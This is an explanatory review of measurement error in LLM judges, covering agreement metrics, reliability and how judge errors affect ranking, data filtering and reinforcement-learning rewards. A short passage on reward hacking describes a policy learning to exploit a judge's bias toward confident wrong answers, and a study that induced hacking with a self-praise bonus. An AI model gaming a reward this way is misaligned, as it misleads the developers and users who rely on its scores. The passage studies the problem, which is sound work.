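# Measurement Error in LLM Judges When Their Scores Are Used to Rank, Filter and Train

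## Judge scores, human labels and measurement error

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score, label or compare texts, most often texts that another language model wrote. It does work that human coders used to do, such as deciding whether an answer is correct, how helpful a reply is, or whether a web page is educational. LLM judges are appealing mainly because human evaluation is expensive. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the systematic study of the method began with a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the test set MT-Bench and found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. Developers now also use the scores to decide which model ranks first, which documents go into a training set and which answers earn reward during training.

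A score's target is the quality it should measure, such as correctness or what careful human coders would say. Nobody observes the target directly, so people use human labels as the reference, and those contain errors too. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, treat the language model as a measuring instrument and warn that errors in the human labels can look like model errors. In their example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise labeled how specific students' study goals were. Their agreement was above 0.85, which is high but still leaves cases on which experts differ. A calibration sample is a set of items that have both a judge score and a human label, and most methods for handling judge error need one.

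Judges work in several formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and gives it an absolute score, such as an integer from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses and picks the better one. For factual questions that the judge might get wrong, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a reference-guided format, in which the prompt also contains a reference answer. A rubric check breaks quality into smaller criteria. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) gave a judge ten claims that a short answer to a science question might contain and asked for a yes or no on each.

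### Ranking, filtering and reward

An evaluator ranks models by their average judge score over a set of tasks, so small errors matter when models are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 200 items per task ten times with the same judge. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which is narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the usual gap between neighbours in the ranking. The paper recommends reading the ranking as broad tiers. In *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real workplace sessions, stronger judges generally graded more severely than weaker ones, so scores from different judges do not belong on one leaderboard.

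Best-of-n applies the same sorting to single answers, without changing the model that writes them. A system generates n answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to score 500,000 German web documents for coherence, information value and educational quality. It then trained three much smaller models to predict those scores and used their predictions to filter documents, with a threshold of 3 for educational quality. The small models can learn any consistent errors the large model makes, and they add errors of their own.

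The third use of judge scores is as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model, called the policy, to write answers that score higher. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes models that Thomson Reuters developed for legal, tax and journalistic work. Their training uses judges for tasks such as drafting, where no program can fully check the result, and programmatic checks for tasks where a program can.

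GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common way to train on such rewards. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores each one and computes an advantage for it:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Chen and colleagues use a similar method called GSPO, which has the same formula for the advantage. If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, the error does no harm here, because the subtraction removes it.

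### Target plus two kinds of error

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum of three terms. In slightly simpler notation, for an item x:

score(x) = target(x) + systematic error(x) + random error

Random error is unrelated to any property of the item. It can come from ambiguous wording or from the sampling step a language model uses to pick its words. Systematic error recurs, either for all items or for items with a given property. A judge may grade everything half a point too high, or it may favour long answers, the answer it reads first, or text from its own model family. Content-dependent errors, which statisticians call differential, are errors that differ between kinds of content.

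Averaging over more items cancels random errors but leaves systematic ones unchanged. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, makes this point under the heading "Bias is not noise". Scoring the same items repeatedly does not cleanly separate the two kinds of error, because it reveals only error that changes from call to call. A judge whose settings make it return the same answer every time can still be wrong on scattered items with no common property. That error is random in the sense used here, but re-scoring would not reveal it.

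A constant offset is the mildest systematic error, and even that depends on the use. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), three human annotators rated each of 100 web documents with the same instructions that an LLM had received. The humans' scores averaged 0.77 points lower. If the excess were the same for every document, it would leave the order of the documents intact, but a cut-off of 3 would admit documents that people would put at 2.23. (The true excess on ordinary web text may be smaller. The researchers sampled evenly across the LLM's scores, which probably over-represents documents that it had scored too high.)

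### Yes/no judgments

Many judges return only accept or reject. The sum of three terms is awkward for these judges because their errors can only underrate a good item or overrate a bad one, so two rates are easier to use. Sensitivity is the share of truly good items that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of truly bad items that it accepts. Instead of the false-positive rate, many papers report specificity, which is one minus that rate.

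Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.20, and give it 100 answers of which 60 are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| All answers | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The judge reports 62% where the truth is 60%. That looks like an excellent result, but it is partly luck. The general relation is

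reported share = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true share

With these rates, a model that is right 10% of the time is reported as 27% accurate, and one that is right 90% of the time as 83% accurate. The two errors cancel exactly only when two thirds of the answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same pattern for a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.30, which overestimates weak models and underestimates strong ones.

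The difference in the brackets is the Youden index, J, which Youden proposed in 1950 as a measure of how good a test is. Here J is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for an uninformative one, and negative when the verdicts are negatively correlated with the true labels, as *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains for medical tests. The gap a judge reports between two models is the true gap multiplied by J, so if one model is truly 10 points better than another, this judge reports a gap of 7 points.

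That holds only if the judge has the same error rates on both models, which *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) treats as the benign case. Suppose a second model is also right 60% of the time but sounds more confident when it is wrong, so the judge accepts 35% of its wrong answers. The judge then scores it at 68% and the first model at 62%. The six-point lead comes entirely from judge error, and adding more tasks would make it look more certain without correcting it.

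Real judges can make one kind of error far more often than the other. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge Zhu tested, accepted 10.4% of the claims that an answer lacked but rejected only 0.1% of those it contained, which puts J at about 0.90. Its errors were also concentrated, with 25 of the 85 on five of the 130 checklist lines.

### Graded scores

For scores on a scale the matching quantity is reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the target and not from error. If the only error is random, then

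reliability = variance of target / (variance of target + variance of random error)

Evaluators usually estimate reliability by scoring the same items several times. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 55.3% of the variance in pointwise scores lay between questions and 44.7% was noise within them, so a small difference between two single scores carries little information. Before training, Chen and colleagues run a similar check by repeatedly scoring several answers to the same prompt. They compare the spread of scores across answers with the spread when the same answer is re-scored. If the two spreads are equal, the reliability is 0.5. They reject judge set-ups in which the re-scoring noise dominates, but they use the check only as a first screen, because a judge can separate answers very consistently on the wrong grounds. Estimates from repeated scoring count systematic error that recurs as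 part of the quality being measured.

Reliability also depends on the answers being judged. Zhu computed KR-20, a standard consistency coefficient for yes/no checklists, and got 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A judge that looks reliable on answers of mixed quality may therefore look unreliable on answers of similar quality, even if its error rate is the same.

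Random error weakens correlations by a predictable amount. It adds to the variance of the scores but, being unrelated to everything else, adds nothing to their covariance with another variable. The correlation divides covariance by the standard deviations, so it shrinks. Charles Spearman worked out the relation in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of labels)

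If a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.55, human labels have a reliability of 0.80, and their true values correlate perfectly, the observed correlation would be about 0.66. A low correlation with human labels may therefore come partly from noise in the labels. Random error in a predictor also shrinks regression slopes. In a simulation by Fang and colleagues, it cut the estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29, while shifting every value up by one unit left the slope unchanged.

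Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities recovers the true correlation in principle, but the result can be very unstable when the reliabilities are low and are themselves estimated from data. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (2023) reports a simulation, modelled on psychological tests, in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

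### When the score becomes an objective

The running example shows why an error that hardly matters in a report can matter in an objective. The judge overrates eight of the 100 answers and underrates six, so its average is only two points too high. Keeping only the answers it accepts removes the six correct answers it underrated but retains all eight wrong answers it overrated, which make up 13% of what remains. Selecting for high scores favours items with positive errors, whatever caused the errors, and the size of this effect depends on how selective one is.

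Choosing among answers to the same prompt also requires a different kind of accuracy from the judge than reporting does. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores across 5,000 prompts. When the judge picked the best of four answers, it achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. Much of the overall correlation arose because the judge's scores reflected which prompts drew good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Landesberg still considers overall correlation a reasonable check for comparing models across many prompts.

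Training can amplify a judge's errors more than selection does, because the policy can learn to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. If the policy writes four wrong answers and the judge accepts one, GRPO gives that answer a positive advantage. With a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers and makes independent errors, this happens to at least one answer in about 59% of all-wrong groups of four. When the errors are random, the accepted answers have nothing in common, so their effects on the policy largely cancel over many groups. But if the judge accepts wrong answers because they sound confident, each update reinforces sounding confident, and a policy that learned this completely could score 100% with every answer wrong.

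Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising the target, or while lowering it. Wang and colleagues induced it deliberately by using GRPO to train a small model on a judge's score plus a bonus for self-praise. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

Someone who wants to optimize a judge's scores therefore starts by measuring how well the judge agrees with human coders on a calibration sample. They then find out which of its errors are random and which depend on the content, since the two need different remedies. The human labels can then be used to correct averages. Before acting on individual scores, it is worth predicting how selection at the intended strength will affect the errors. Ranking, filtering or training comes only after these steps, with new human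 labels collected along the way to check that the target is rising with the score.

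## Measuring how far a judge agrees with human coders

An agreement study compares a judge's labels with the labels that people gave the same items. It costs little compared with the ranking, filtering or training that will rely on the judge, and the human-labelled items can serve as a calibration sample for later corrections. How informative the agreement figure is depends on the study's set-up, which many papers describe only in part.

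### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator draws a random sample from the texts the judge will score, since agreement on clear-cut examples may not carry over to the rest. At least two people label each text without seeing the judge's labels or each other's. They and the judge use the same codebook, which defines the categories and gives rules for borderline cases; the judge receives it in its prompt. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users dispute their answers, came close to this design. One expert labeled 320 responses, sampled to cover all the models and topics, and a second expert independently labeled 100 of them.

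Two coders are the minimum because a judge's agreement with people means little until one knows how well people agree with each other. Suppose two coders each mislabel 10% of yes/no items, at random and independently. They will agree on 82% of items, since both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. A perfect judge would agree with either coder on only 90%, and a judge that errs as often as they do would agree on 82%. The same 82% would be a poor result if the coders had agreed with each other on 95%. (This arithmetic needs independent errors. A judge that shares the coders' mistakes gets a higher figure without being any more accurate.)

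A judge's measured agreement with humans can change a lot depending on the reference chosen. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found agreement rates with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. One judge in the review had an agreement rate of 0.83 when it only had to match at least one expert, and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

Papers often omit details about annotators that readers need to interpret agreement figures. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing (NLP) papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but they reported any annotator training for only 18.7% and released usable guidelines for 34.1%. Studies that used people to evaluate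 model output, which most resemble judge validations, reported less than studies that built datasets. Some training probably took place but went unreported. Still, if a judge matches annotators whose preparation is unknown, readers cannot tell whether it met a high or low standard.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two sets of labels match. The judge in the running example correctly labels 54 of the 60 correct answers and 32 of the 40 wrong ones, so it agrees with error-free human labels on 86% of the answers.

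Some of this agreement would arise by chance, and the amount depends on how common each label is. If only 10% of answers are correct, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the human labels on 90% of them. Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, which *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of LLM judges, uses as its main measure:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

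Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own overall rates of accepting and rejecting but ignored the items. In the example, the human coders accept 60% of answers and the judge accepts 62%. By chance, both would accept 0.60 × 0.62 = 37.2% of answers and both would reject 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2%, so chance agreement is 52.4%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.524) / (1 − 0.524) = 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is what the judge that rejects everything gets.

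Now give the same judge a harder set of tasks, on which only 10% of answers are correct.

| | 60% of answers correct | 10% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Youden index (J) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share the judge accepts | 62% | 27% |
| Percent agreement | 86% | 81% |
| Chance agreement | 52.4% | 68.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.40 |
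| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.37 |

On a widely used scale of verbal labels, the same judge's agreement would be "substantial" on the easier tasks and only "fair" on the harder ones. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, since 18 of every 27 answers that the judge accepts on the harder tasks are wrong. But kappa depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers as well as on the judge, so a kappa from one dataset is a poor guide to agreement on another with a different mix. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate transfer better between datasets, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. Estimating them requires enough correct and wrong answers, and a random sample of 100 from the harder tasks would contain only about ten correct answers from which to estimate sensitivity.

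Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha handles any number of coders and missing labels. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of positive labels, whereas alpha uses the pooled labels of all raters. Alpha is therefore slightly lower than kappa when a judge accepts far more often than the human coders do, as in the right-hand column.

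On graded scales, an exact match is often too strict a test. Weighted versions of kappa penalize a disagreement according to its size, and the quadratic version uses the squared distance between the two scores. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge exactly matched the aggregated labels of five experts on 66.7% of items on a five-level scale. It was within one level on 98.5%, and the quadratic kappa was 0.84. The experts' kappas with each other on this scale ran from 0.74 to 0.90, but this comparison favors the judge, because aggregating five people's labels removes some of their random error and gives a cleaner reference than one expert's labels. A fairer comparison pairs the judge with one expert at a time. Across the paper's three criteria, those kappas ran from 0.66 to 0.88, and the kappas between experts ran from 0.62 to 0.91, so the judge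 agreed with individual experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

Both coefficients are unstable when nearly all labels fall in one category, because chance agreement is then close to observed agreement and a few labels can change kappa a lot. For *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators checked whether model-written analyses of human rights cases contained certain steps. They agreed on 97% of items, yet a multi-rater version of kappa was only 0.14. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures, which seems right. For yes/no labels, the full two-by-two table of counts is better, because a reader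 can compute both raw agreement and the corrected figures from it.

### A replication of 14 coding tasks

The broadest direct comparison of models with people comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes/no coding task from each of 14 published studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 random texts for each task. Thirteen language models and the three researchers, who are PhD students with training in political science, labeled the texts using the same codebooks. The researchers did not practice or discuss hard cases, because that would have given them rules that the models never saw.

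The researchers split the tasks by how well the human coders agreed. On the seven more reliable tasks, the coders' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the coders. On the seven less reliable tasks, the coders' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Alpha among the coders was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, on which pairs of coders agreed only slightly more than half the time.

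"Comparable" fairly describes the better models, though 0.47 is well short of 0.61. Nakamura and colleagues point out that a trained coding team would probably have set a higher benchmark. To check that the result did not depend on the codebooks they had put together from the published articles, they repeated the exercise on three more studies, using other researchers' detailed codebooks. On one of these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, whose alpha with each other was 0.45.

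The replication also included 165 paid crowd workers, each of whom labeled 20 texts from one task. They agreed with the three coders much less than the models did. For two of the tasks, the researchers also compared groups on easy texts, those the models had disagreed about least. The coders matched the models on these texts 96% of the time, while the crowd workers matched them 66% of the time. A judge that beats crowd workers may therefore still fall short of attentive coders.

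Smaller validation studies also often find that judges agree with humans nearly as well as humans agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable AI behaviour, a judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71, almost exactly as in the running example. The annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. The 88.9% comes from 90 pairs of labels, so its margin of error is about ±6.5 percentage points, and the study could not have detected a modest shortfall in the judge's agreement.

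A model can also match human coders when neither is good enough. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) compared human and LLM coding of evaluative language, a specialized and rather subjective task in linguistics. The model did better than trainee linguists and roughly matched a senior researcher, but overall agreement was so low that the paper advises against training classifiers on human or model labels.

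### Cases where people agree and the judge does not

When human coders agree closely, noise in their labels explains less of a judge's disagreement with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between two of them was 0.967. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with the human average at only 0.275 and 0.340, and scored answers too high by 23 and 9.5 points on average. Averaging nine people who agree so closely leaves almost no noise in the human scores. The judges also gave an identical score in all three repeats for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, so noise from call to call cannot explain the disagreement either. It comes from stable error in the judges. Both judges are old and small, and the answers came from a very weak model, so these results tell us little about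 a current frontier judge.

Newer models can fall short on harder material. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on coding features of rituals in 567 ethnographic excerpts. Two human coders labelled six of the features, all kinds of synchronized behaviour. The coders' kappa for synchronized singing was 0.92, but the best model's F1 score was only 0.75. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, so it is not on the same scale as kappa. For synchronized dancing, the coders' kappa and the best model's F1 were both 0.79. Across the six features, models did better where people agreed more, which fits the political science results, but high human agreement did not guarantee that any model would do well.

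A judge can agree with a human coder about as well as two coders agree with each other and still miss many of the labels the coders share. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* sorted each chatbot's reaction to a challenge into four categories: it maintained its claim, modified it, abandoned it or replaced it. The judge's kappa with the main human coder was 0.52, and the two coders' kappa with each other was 0.54. Yet on the items where both coders gave the same label, the judge gave that label only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, raised this to 85.2%. The paper attributes the problem to fine distinctions that are hard for everyone, but that can explain only part of it, since the two coders agreed on these items.

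### Three readings of a disagreement

When a judge accepts an answer that a careful human coder rejected, the judge may be wrong, the coder may be wrong, or the text and the codebook may allow both labels. A single pair of labels is not enough to tell which of these is true, and each calls for a different response.

Tiwari's judges are a clear case of judge error. Researchers find evidence of human error when they audit the reference. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a study in which models marked problematic passages in texts and researchers checked a sample of the marks without knowing which annotator had made them. The marks they accepted as correct overlapped with the human annotations by only 24% on a strict count and 51% on a looser one, which led them to audit the human annotations as well. Goodall and colleagues found that their human coders rarely reported a feature that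 was absent but missed 51% of those present. If a reference leaves out that much, some of a model's apparent false positives will be correct.

Human labels can have systematic errors as well as lapses. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people a description of a model that overstated its quality, understated it or was accurate, and then had them use the model. How people's opinions of the model changed with use depended on whether it met their expectations and on how confident they felt. Their performance on the tasks did not predict the change. The participants were users giving impressions without a codebook, so the result applies more to preference ratings than to careful coding.

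Ambiguity is harder to establish, and Nakamura and colleagues provide the best evidence for it. They held out one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they split. If coders made mistakes at random, a split between two of them would do little to predict whether a model matched the third. The models also disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts where the coders had split.

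A text can be hard and still have one right answer, so shared difficulty does not establish that a text is ambiguous. To help separate the two, the researchers recruited specialists for two of the tasks. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that the models found clear but only 60% on texts that divided the models, so expertise did not settle the hard cases. For a task about whether presidential advisers were discussing an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers also rewrote a vague codebook with firmer definitions and rules for mixed cases. The coders' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models improved nearly as much, though two small ones got worse. A good part of the original disagreement had therefore come from the instructions. But firmer instructions can also change what is being measured. Coders told simply to count a keyword would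 agree almost perfectly while measuring something other than the intended concept.

Forcing raters to choose one label can create disagreement where none exists. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider items for which a rater finds both yes and no reasonable. A person and a judge may see such an item the same way but choose different labels, which counts as disagreement. In an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models, choosing a judge by the usual agreement check led to one that performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. They recommend asking raters to mark every label they could defend. For yes/no questions, it also works to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

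*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) adds a second pair of human annotators to estimate how much of a judge's disagreement comes from the task. This pair works from the same instructions as the model, while other people supply the reference labels. The pair's consistent errors against the reference are used to estimate the errors caused by the task, and any errors the judge makes beyond those are counted as its own. The estimate is rough because people also make random errors, but it requires only a few extra labels.

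### Whether human labels deserve priority

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that researchers should not automatically prefer a human label to a model's when the two differ, because recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and both have trouble with the same texts. They advise running several models, sending the texts on which the models disagree to human reviewers, and improving the codebook until clearer rules no longer help. For texts that stay ambiguous, they report a range. For example, if 50 of 100 texts are clearly positive and another 15 are ambiguous, the share of positives lies between 50% and 65%.

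The argument is a good reason not to treat any single human label as the truth, but a weaker reason to treat judge and coder as interchangeable, because agreement rates ignore the pattern of errors. Percent agreement, kappa and alpha all count a missed positive and a false alarm as one disagreement each. In the ethnographic study, people tended to miss features, while most models tended to report features that were not there. Two such raters can have similar agreement rates but distort the results in opposite directions. The models also agreed poorly with each other, with an average kappa of 0.23 compared with 0.57 for the human coders, which suggests that much of the models' error was specific to each model.

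Close agreement among judges does not show that they are correct, because they may have learned the same habits. In *M-GATE*, a translation benchmark (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), three small judges scored 300 sentences that a model had translated out of English and back. The judges' alpha with each other was 0.82, compared with 0.69 for three professional annotators, but the average judge score correlated with the average human score at only 0.78.

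Human labels can also expose a judge's systematic errors, even if they are no more accurate than the judge's scores, as long as the coders' errors are unrelated to the judge's. Coders who make random slips will still reveal, over enough items, that a judge overrates confident answers. This fails when people and judges share a bias. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) showed 556 people and 13 models pairs of passages and asked which better matched a given literary style. Switching the label on the AI-written passage from AI to human raised its selection rate by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among models. Coders who see authorship labels would partly share the judge's bias, so an agreement study should hide who wrote each text.

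### Errors behind the same agreement figure

If someone plans to optimize a judge's scores, the direction of its errors matters as much as their number. For example, three judges might each grade 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and mislabel 14.

| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Kappa | Reported share correct | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
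| Strict judge | 14 | 0 | 86% | 0.72 | 46% | 0% |
| Running example | 6 | 8 | 86% | 0.71 | 62% | 13% |
| Lenient judge | 0 | 14 | 86% | 0.69 | 74% | 19% |

No agreement study of ordinary size could distinguish these kappas. Yet a filter using the strict judge would discard some good answers and keep no bad ones, while nearly a fifth of the answers the lenient judge keeps would be wrong. The judge in the running example is the best of the three for estimating the average. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that real models differ in this way when they label social media and political text. Some err towards leniency, which makes online discussion look safer than it is, and others towards neutrality, which makes opinion look less polarized than it is. Researchers who switch models midway through a study could reverse their conclusion without changing anything else.

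An agreement figure also does not show which kinds of answers the judge gets wrong. The judge in the running example accepts eight wrong answers. Agreement would be 86% whether those eight had nothing in common or all sounded confident, but the second case is much worse for training. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even in ordinary statistics, labels with 95% accuracy can badly bias a later estimate if the errors are related to the variables under study, and Fang and colleagues caution that high agreement between raters does not rule this out. Pooled agreement can also overstate how well a judge separates answers to the same prompt, as it did for Landesberg's judge. To find out which kinds of answers the judge gets wrong, one has to divide the calibration sample by properties of the text, such as length, tone or source, and compare the judge's two error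 rates across the groups.

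## Separating random error from errors tied to content

A judge that makes random mistakes can distort a result less than one that makes fewer mistakes tied to content. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) showed this by simulating 10,000 patient records. About half the patients took a new drug that raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. Three artificial annotators then labeled which records mentioned the side effect.

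| | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2 | Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Annotator 3 | Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Annotator 1 makes more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others, but those mistakes are unrelated to treatment. They shrink the difference between the two groups, just as the judge in the running example shrank the gap between two models, and on average they cannot create or reverse a difference. Annotator 2 makes the drug look safer than it is, and annotator 3 makes it look more dangerous. Annotator 1 is off by 0.38 and annotator 3 by 0.43, so a slightly noisier annotator 1 would have done worse than annotator 3. Labeling more records would not bring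 any of the three closer to 1.0.

Yang and Wang also had eight language models rescore student essays from a trial of a literacy program. The program's estimated effect was 0.44 with the human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model that came closest to 0.44 had scores that correlated at 0.65 with the human ones, although another model's scores correlated at 0.73, the highest of the eight. If the errors had been purely random, one would expect the better-correlated scores to come closer.

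Finding out which errors a judge makes takes three steps: rescoring the same items under varied conditions, comparing its scores with those of human coders within groups of similar texts, and editing texts to test whether a suspected property changes the score.

### Rescoring the same items

Several judge models score every item under several paraphrased prompts, repeating each call a few times. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends this sampling over prompts, models and repeated calls because minor choices of prompt or model shifted its results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

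The paraphrases should change the wording but not the task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, requires them to share the rubric, the answer format and the level of reasoning. In a test on multiple-choice questions, one of the five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before giving an answer. Marking those replies wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

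The judge also has to generate a new response for each repeated call. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that the service handling the calls had returned a stored copy of an earlier response for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, splits the variance of such scores by source. In simplified form:

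score = overall average + item + judge + prompt + item × judge + item × prompt + prompt × judge + rerun noise

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. Suppose judge A gives two essays 8 and 6, and judge B gives them 6 and 4. Judge A is two points more lenient on both, so there is no interaction. If judge B instead gives both essays a 6, judge A's leniency depends on the essay, which the item × judge term captures.

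In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score each of 977 Brazilian student essays three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Source of variance | Share | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Nothing: this is mostly real quality, plus any error all the judges share |
| Essay topic | 3.5% | As above |
| Judge (severity) | 16.7% | More judges |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% | More judges |
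| Judge × essay | 14.3% | More judges |
| Rerun noise | 7.8% | More reruns or more judges |

Based on these components, a single score from a randomly chosen judge typically lies about 98 points from the average that many such judges would give the same essay. Averaging ten reruns of that judge would reduce this gap only to 89 points, while averaging one score from each of five judges would reduce it to 44. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the noise between reruns, depending on the judge, and barely changed how severe the judges were.

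Other judges can be much noisier. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimated that measurement error accounts for 42% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. According to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), if a judge's reliability is acceptable but its scores are inconsistent across prompt wordings, the prompt needs revision. If its reliability is low, the model itself is probably unsuited to the task.

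An evaluator who reports an average needs a different calculation, in which each component shrinks with the number of things averaged over:

variance of average = item/N + judge/M + prompt/V + (item × judge)/(N × M) + (item × prompt)/(N × V) + (prompt × judge)/(V × M) + rerun noise/(N × M × V × R)

Here each name stands for that component's variance, and N, M, V and R are the numbers of items, judges, prompts and repeats. Messing applied a fuller version to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three judges and 141 responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, differences between items in the same hazard category for 20.8%, the item × judge interaction for 16.7%, and the prompt × judge interaction for 12.4%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in severity between judges accounted for over 94% of the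 variance of MT-Bench scores under the default design.

Rerun noise also contributed less than 0.5% of the error in Messing's average, although it was large for single items, because the formula divides it by the total number of calls. Anyone who filters documents or rewards answers acts on single scores, so this noise is not averaged out. For the average, Messing projected that three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Using all five prompts and eight repeats with the three judges would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

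When the aim is to compare models, a judge may also favor a particular model's answers. Anand estimated this model × judge term with 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompts each. More test items do not reduce it, so the reliability of a comparison by a single judge cannot exceed

variance between models / (variance between models + variance of model × judge)

For pointwise scores on MT-Bench, this ceiling was 0.80 for a pool of six current judges. It fell to 0.60 when Anand added three others, including a deliberately weak one. The ceiling was much higher for pairwise comparisons, at 0.99.

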